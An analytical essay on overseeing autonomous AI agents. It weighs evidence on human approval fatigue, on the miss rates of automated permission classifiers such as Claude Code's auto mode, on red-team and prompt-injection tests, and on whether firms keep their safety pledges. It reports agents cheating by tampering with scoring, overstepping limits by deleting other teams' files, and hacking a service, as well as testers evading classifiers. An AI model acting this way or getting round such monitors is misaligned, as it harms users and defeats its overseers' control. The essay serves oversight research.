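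### Replies, and how the authors answer

Critics of this case object first that it would give up the benefits of full autonomy. Supporters of full autonomy hope that highly capable AI will help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and argue that it could compensate for human error. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such an AI should leave people some control. Bengio and colleagues would seek many of the scientific benefits from a system that does not act, and suggest making agents safer by confining them to one field, shortening the period over which they can plan, or reducing the actions open to them. These answers work well for research but less well for jobs that depend on a fast response, such as blocking a cyberattack.

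The levels of autonomy are also unclear. The table in the 2025 paper places any model that "creates & executes new code" at the fifth level, while the text reserves full autonomy for code that goes beyond predefined constraints. Under the table's definition, a programming agent is fully autonomous even if a person approves every command, but under the text's definition it may not be, even when it runs unattended all night. Mitchell and colleagues concede that researchers have not agreed on the levels, but think that any clear distinction is better than calling everything from a chatbot upwards an "agent". The text's definition is the better one, and it requires somebody to write the constraints down.

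Competition pushes companies towards more autonomy, whatever they would prefer. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this problem, and hope that governments would agree more easily if a safer kind of AI already offered many of the same benefits.

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. But Comet and Muse now shop for their users. The Daily Pensive (2026), a news digest, reported in May that Claude Code could work on one objective for days, with automated tests determining when it had finished. According to One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, AI companies aim to build long-running agents that need no human intervention.

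Experience with autonomous agents has not been entirely reassuring. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, admitted that even she could be overconfident about such agents.

The existence of a product changes what its opponents can usefully ask for, even though it does not show that the product is safe. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) ask developers and deployers to specify what an agent may do without approval, to require explicit verification before consequential steps, and to design the work so that supervisors stay alert. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will soon make supervision unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take. They also doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person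 to judge, whereas an agent's user is expected to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way.

Their new paper also weakens the 2025 paper's case for preferring semi-autonomous agents. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on agents lose the skills and attention needed to catch an agent's mistakes. If that is right, semi-autonomous agents are less safe than the 2025 paper assumed, and a company may gain very little by replacing an unsupervised agent with one that asks for approval 200 times a day.

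## Can people supervise agents at work?

Most of the proposals so far, including Singapore's framework and the six agencies' guidance, depend on a person to approve an agent's riskiest actions. This protects a company only if the person notices the dangerous request among the harmless ones. People may miss it for two well-known reasons. They pay less attention when they must approve many requests (approval fatigue), and they tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

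### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test comparing human approval with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission requests as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

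The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

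If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The drop among testers looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 requests by then may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue cannot be the main problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

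Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers were also paid to finish an exercise on code that wasn't their own, so they had less reason to protect a database than an engineer who would have to rebuild it. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The study is good evidence that casual approval catches very little, but weaker evidence about people who review carefully. In an earlier article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully checks every action. The classifier has also missed more in some other tests.

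### What users do with real requests

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests is weak evidence by itself that people review carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 99% of the requests were harmless. The settings people choose are better evidence. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Among active users of the command-line version, 43% have created standing permissions for interpreters such as Python, which in practice let the agent run almost anything.

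*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these cases to users who had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, and the prompt does not show them.

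Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

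This comparison is closer to real work than the experiment is, but it is weaker evidence that the mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so one group may have had more careful users or easier tasks. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it is if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions. Anthropic also doesn't report checking the model's scores against human judgement.

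### What independent studies found

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

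Several differences could explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They read descriptions in plain language instead of computer commands, they made only 18 decisions, and they should have refused more than a third of the requests. A reviewer at work may see one dangerous request in hundreds. Even in these favourable conditions, participants let through two in five of the actions that nobody had asked for. Some of these actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which almost nine in ten people allowed.

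Field data suggest that reviewers become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents may have improved during that time, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. But the size of the changes stayed about the same, and the reviewers who became more lenient also commented less.

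Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Fewer than half of survey respondents (47.7%) said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that answering a request every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

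Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear about more problems and face more approval requests.

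People are also poor judges of their own supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers knew that those checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Managers will therefore learn very little by asking staff whether they checked an agent's work properly.

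Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This suggests that training could help, though some of the gain may have come from practice.

### Automation bias among doctors

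The evidence on automation bias is stronger in medicine, because researchers can compare how the same expert performs with good and bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 45%.

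Many of these radiologists followed bad advice even though they were doing the job they had trained for, one image at a time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. People supervising agents may therefore be prone to defer, because an agent's requests often make sense only in light of earlier steps.

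Results from real clinics are less worrying. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. They could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that professionals with their own patients keep their own judgement. However, the researchers did not deliberately give the doctors wrong advice, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught it.

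### Plans, exceptions and outcomes

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these studies mostly test the wrong kind of supervision. A finance director supervises a purchasing clerk by approving the budget, handling unusual cases and examining the accounts, without watching every keystroke. People could supervise agents in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several such alternatives to approve-or-reject prompts, including reviewing plans in advance and marking irreversible actions.

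Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, so they evidently read the plans. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, so the figure does not show that they notice dangers. An agent can also depart from its plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. If the office manager approves a plan to "collect quotes, choose the cheapest and pay", the plan will not show that one supplier's quote contains a fraudster's bank details.

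Checkpoints during a task can reduce the time lost to an agent's errors. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when a check would save more time than it took, given how often the agent erred and how much work an error would spoil. In their experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment measured time lost to ordinary errors, so it doesn't show whether people would catch a dangerous action at a checkpoint.

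Reviewing outcomes comes too late for irreversible actions, and it is also difficult. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of twelve attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident about the errors they missed.

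The remaining option is supervision by exception, where software handles routine actions and a person sees only the unusual or irreversible ones. Some companies already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves most work to auto mode but checks each step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Garner Health's platform engineering manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so these examples show that the arrangement is practical but don't establish how well it works.

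A company can also reduce the number of requests people have to judge by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed workspace with limited access to anything outside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% this way.

Someone still has to decide what counts as an exception, and Yan's experiment suggests that users should not decide alone. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, a smaller share than people who reviewed every action individually. "Never" would have been the better rule for private data, because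 the task required none, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. A company's security staff could set that rule once for everyone.

In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 actions, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Removing eight easy decisions did not noticeably help people catch unrequested actions. But 18 decisions take only a couple of minutes, and any benefit from fewer requests should be larger over a full working day.

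### One reviewer's day

Suppose one employee approves requests from the company's purchasing agents, and one request in 200 is dangerous. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. A careful check, such as comparing a supplier's bank details with a separate record, might take two minutes.

The number of dangerous requests the employee misses depends on how quickly attention fades. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who works perfectly up to a certain number of requests and then tires. With a capacity of 50, the chance of catching a dangerous request is

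r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − 50))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far that day. The 50th request gets full attention, the 70th gets 60%, and from the 90th onwards the reviewer catches only one dangerous request in five. Turan assumed these values and did not measure them in people, so they serve here as an optimistic case. For a pessimistic case, the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests among the day's first 50 and 5% after that, as Anthropic's testers did. The table covers a month of 20 working days and assumes that the reviewer starts each day fresh.

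| Requests a day | Daily time at 8 seconds each | Daily time at 2 minutes each | Dangerous requests a month | Missed, optimistic case | Missed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 13 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 100 | 74 | 94 |

An employee can carefully review ten agent requests a day with little effort, so a company has no good excuse for reviewing them badly. Reviewing 100 takes most of a morning, and the employee will be tempted to glance at them instead. One person can't carefully check 1,000 a day, and even under optimistic assumptions would miss about three-quarters of the dangerous ones. The company would need 20 reviewers to limit each to 50 requests a day.

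Now suppose an automated check sees the 1,000 requests first and sends the employee only those it would block. If it flags 89% of dangerous requests and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic found in two separate tests, the employee receives eight or nine requests a day. Reviewing these carefully takes less than 20 minutes, and about half of them are dangerous, which probably makes it easier to stay alert. However, 11 dangerous requests a month never reach the employee. This is much better than asking one person to approve everything, but its safety depends mostly on the automated check.

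Sending more requests to a person can make a company less safe. In Turan's simulation of 125 actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 let 39% of the dangerous actions through when every action needed approval. The best policy sent the reviewer 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a fraudulent payment among dozens of harmless requests. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it cannot prove that they do, but the assumption fits what Anthropic and Yu and colleagues observed.

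### A trial that could settle the question

Most of this evidence comes from short experiments, surveys or a company's own records. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar problem in the wider field, where most work is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. No study described above randomly assigned employees to different kinds of approval in their own jobs and followed them for months.

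A company could run such a trial fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign teams to approve every step, to approve plans with a few checkpoints, or to approve only exceptions. Outside researchers would occasionally plant a request that looked dangerous but could do no harm, such as a payment to a changed bank account that the finance system would quietly block. They would have to plant some requests after the plan had been approved and let some pass the automated check unflagged. Otherwise, the trial would miss the main weaknesses of approving plans and approving only exceptions.

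They would count the planted requests that each group stopped, the harmless requests it blocked and the hours it spent. About 25 independent tests per group would usually be enough to detect a large difference, such as approval by step catching 15% of the planted requests and approval by exception catching 50%. Telling 50% from 60% would take nearly 400 tests per group, and more if the same people faced several tests. Several companies would therefore have to pool their results.

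The trial should also vary the number of requests, because a method that works at ten a day may fail at 100. Half the reviewers could learn afterwards which planted requests they had missed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after seeing their results, but a single correct task may be enough to dull attention again. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, and a trial lasting several months could show whether regular feedback keeps reviewers alert or whether they get used to it.

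## Do automated guard rails catch enough?

Automated checks already approve or block the actions of many agents. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan unless someone changes the setting, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode's classifier catches far more dangerous commands than casual human reviewers do, but a company also needs to know its miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Published miss rates for auto mode range from 0% to 81%.

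### Auto mode's own figures

When auto mode was new, Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Where the actions came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Ordinary use of Claude Code by Anthropic's employees | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real overeager actions | Sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Generated attempts to send confidential data outside | 5.7% missed |

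The 17% miss rate matters most to an ordinary company, because overeagerness accounts for most of the incidents Anthropic has described. It is also the least certain of the three figures. The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The set could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may be more likely to miss those. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the classifier's first stage, which may have made the measured miss rate too low.

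In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it could take a vague remark such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

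### What the rates mean at 100,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a typical day looks like this:

- dangerous actions stopped: 20 × 0.83 ≈ 17
- dangerous actions missed: 20 × 0.17 ≈ 3
- false alarms: 99,980 × 0.004 ≈ 400

Only about 17 of the 417 blocked actions, or 4%, are dangerous. In the earlier example of one employee reviewing flagged requests, the false-alarm rate was the same, but about half of the flagged requests were dangerous. That share was higher because one in 200 of all requests was dangerous, compared with one in 5,000 actions here. When dangerous actions are rare, even a very accurate check blocks mostly harmless ones.

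The number of blocks is poor evidence that a check is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 checked actions, all harmless, would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one block. To tell whether the blocks were useful, Gusto would have to look at what the classifier blocked.

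The 400 false alarms are tolerable because auto mode sends most of them back to the agent, which tries another way. Reviewing all 417 blocks at two minutes each would take a person almost 14 hours a day.

Anthropic could have used a stricter check, the quick first stage on its own, which missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the example, this would stop about two more dangerous actions a day but cause about 8,100 more false alarms, or about 3,900 for each extra dangerous action stopped. That trade-off is a bad one for file edits, but it may be worthwhile for payments to new accounts, which are rare and hard to reverse. A company that designs its own check should therefore make it stricter for irreversible actions.

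Three misses a day add up to 750 in a year of 250 working days. If each costs $50 to fix, the company loses $37,500 a year, which it might well accept. But if a single miss could let an agent delete the customer database, the average cost understates the possible loss, and the company needs a limit that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a login without permission to delete anything.

### Two tests by outside companies

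Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic had used the other set to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%, so the improvement seems real. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use,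 since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested three Claude models in auto mode against prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. This is an excellent result for the models, but it is very little evidence about the classifier. Even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop.

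The same test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the review, a reduction of roughly 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review.

Attacks could still succeed even though none of the 720 attempts did. If all the attempts were independent, this result would make a true success rate above about 0.4% unlikely. But the ten attempts at each scenario tend to end the same way, and 72 separate scenarios can only make a rate above about 4% unlikely. The attacks were also fixed in advance and aimed at an older Claude model. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports a small later test in which an outside researcher succeeded against auto mode in ten of 15 runs.

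### 81% missed on ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published miss rate. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of work on computer systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent could touch, how much it could affect or how risky the action was. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers checked each against an answer key. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (likely range 74% to 87%). Its classifier evaluated 160 of the actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

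Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to a difference in workload and don't consider the two figures contradictory. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified that difference in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November 2026 they ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three tools' checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded what was permitted. Claude Code's check blocked 46% of those actions and 37% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

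In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of job tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the check never received the rule and could not have applied it.

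Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and submitted the same actions again.

| Check | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures come from only 24 dangerous actions, and the check missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the original requests. But the drop to two misses is larger than that variation.

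Much of the 81% therefore reflects vague requests rather than the classifier, but the figure still matters because office managers do give vague instructions. If a manager tells the purchasing agent to "cancel the old chair orders", the agent may cancel another department's, and the company should expect an automated check to let this happen more often than not. A careful human approver would have had no rule to follow either, but might have known whose orders they were, or asked.

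Stating the limits helped even more by changing what the agents did. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none of them proposed an action that went too far. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. A company can get this benefit without changing its software, but its results probably won't be quite as good. The researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A company's own limits will have gaps, like the instructions that didn't forbid Claude from submitting a form to the police.

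Using a stronger model for the check did not solve the problem. A stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of Codex's 84 dangerous actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of Claude Code's 24, but this does not show that it recognised them as dangerous, because it refused to answer every time the check reached its second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Using Opus 5.5 also raised the number of false alarms from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

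More information helped only once the limits were clear. Using the same procedure with several models, Yang and colleagues found that stating the limits cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and that adding the results of the agent's tools cut it to 2%. If the purchasing agent cancels "order 4417", a check needs those results to determine which department placed the order. Auto mode withholds tool results from the classifier to guard against prompt injection, so it is safer for ordinary software to look up the order's owner and pass only that fact to the classifier.

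Even clear limits do not guarantee a correct decision. Codex's check separately rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and still approved 16 of them, usually because it classed the effects as small or reversible. A fixed rule that blocks every poorly authorised action would have stopped all 16.

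A check can also allow damage by approving exactly what the user requested. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases in auto mode. In one, a user asked Claude to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the check a short report of what changed. A decision typically took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This works for files and databases, but a company cannot use a sandbox to test an email to a real customer or a payment that leaves the bank.

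### GovernBench and the cost of caution

Policy engines apply fixed rules to an agent's actions. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes an engine that allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. The engine also requires specific evidence. For example, an agent might need an approved change ticket to release new software, and other documents would not substitute for it.

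The researchers tested the engine on GovernBench, a set of 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including healthcare and finance. Some cases contained forged, outdated or contradictory evidence. The engine made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. When the researchers removed the evidence requirement, the engine wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases.

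The perfect safety score shows only that the software applies its rules correctly, because the answer key follows the same rules as the engine. The test doesn't measure whether a company would write the right rules, or whether the facts an agent submits would be as neatly labelled as they were in the test.

A second test comes closer to that question. Two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, without seeing the engine's decisions. They agreed that 80 actions should go ahead, 20 needed a person's review and 50 were forbidden. The engine again allowed none of the 70 actions that needed review or were forbidden, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable ones to a person. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report this as 20% because they divide by all 150 cases, but it is 37.5% of the acceptable actions. At that rate, if a company's agents took 1,000 acceptable actions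 of this kind a day, staff would have to review 375 of them, and tired reviewers might then approve the few actions that should be stopped.

Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small language model from Google, did better on the same cases. It also allowed nothing it should have stopped, and it sent only one acceptable action to a person. This does not prove that models are safer checks than fixed rules, because zero misses in 70 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. The two judges' perfect agreement also suggests that the cases were clear, and nobody was trying to mislead the model. The engine's 30 errors also have a simpler fix. They all came from rules that were more cautious than the judges, so the engine's owners could rewrite those rules and keep the ones that forbid dangerous actions.

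### How often the agent attempts something dangerous

The number of dangerous actions that get through is the number an agent attempts multiplied by the check's miss rate. The example so far has assumed 20 attempts a day, but the actual number depends heavily on which model the agent uses.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating can mean tampering with the way the task is scored, or crossing a boundary to finish it. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, one agent that had to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results, averaged over 25 scenarios:

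| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If the company in the example switched from Claude Fable 5.2 to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and dangerous attempts rose in proportion to these rates, there would be about 306 a day instead of 20. A check with a 17% miss rate would let through about 52 instead of three, and halving the miss rate would still let through about 26. The real increase could be much smaller, because the scenarios measure cheating rather than dangerous actions, and ordinary purchasing may offer fewer incentives to cheat.

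Small differences in the table mean little, since Faisal gives a likely range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 alone. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers. The ranking also depends on the danger being tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, so a company whose agent reads a lot of outside email might reasonably choose a different model from a company whose agent works only on internal files.

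*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that models are becoming harder to monitor. A company therefore cannot assume that better models will make checks easier to run.

### A shared test on real incidents

Almost every figure above comes from a different set of actions, and developers paid for or ran several of the tests of their own checks. Outsiders could settle much of the dispute by running every check on the same real incidents.

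Testers would first have to collect real incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. About 43% involve overeagerness and 17% destructive actions, and 739 describe significant or severe harm. A model sorted the reports and nobody has verified them, so testers would need to reconstruct each incident before using it. Because developers can train on anything public, part of the test should come from companies' private logs and stay secret.

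Companies may hesitate to open those logs, but there is a precedent. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two employees of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

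For each incident, the testers would write down what the user had authorised before seeing any check's decision. They would then run each check twice, once with the user's original words and once with the limits stated, because Yang and colleagues' results show that a single miss rate would not reveal the difference between the two. They would mix in thousands of harmless actions to measure false alarms, and report results separately for accidents and attacks.

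Distinguishing a 17% miss rate from a 7% one would take about 165 independent incidents for each check, roughly three times as many as Anthropic had. That is feasible if several companies contribute. If 20 in every 100,000 actions are dangerous, testers would have to read about 825,000 actions to find that many incidents by sampling ordinary work, which is unrealistic. They would have to rely mostly on incidents that somebody noticed, and add a smaller random sample of complete sessions to look for kinds of damage that nobody had reported.

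## Would commitments hold, and who could enforce them?

A guard rail protects people only while the company keeps it switched on. Managers have a reason to ignore or rewrite a promise to limit agents if it reduces the company's sales. AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, long enough to see whether they keep them.

### Scores on the White House and Seoul pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that joined the White House's 2023 pledge. It split the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled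 the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. The companies had not promised to publish all of this information, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. High scores can also mislead, because companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them. The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies' behaviour, since the top scorers may already have been doing what they pledged.

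The Seoul pledge of 2024 is easier to check because it required each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six of them an F and none better than a B-. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories in December 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not published theirs by June 2026, almost 16 months late.

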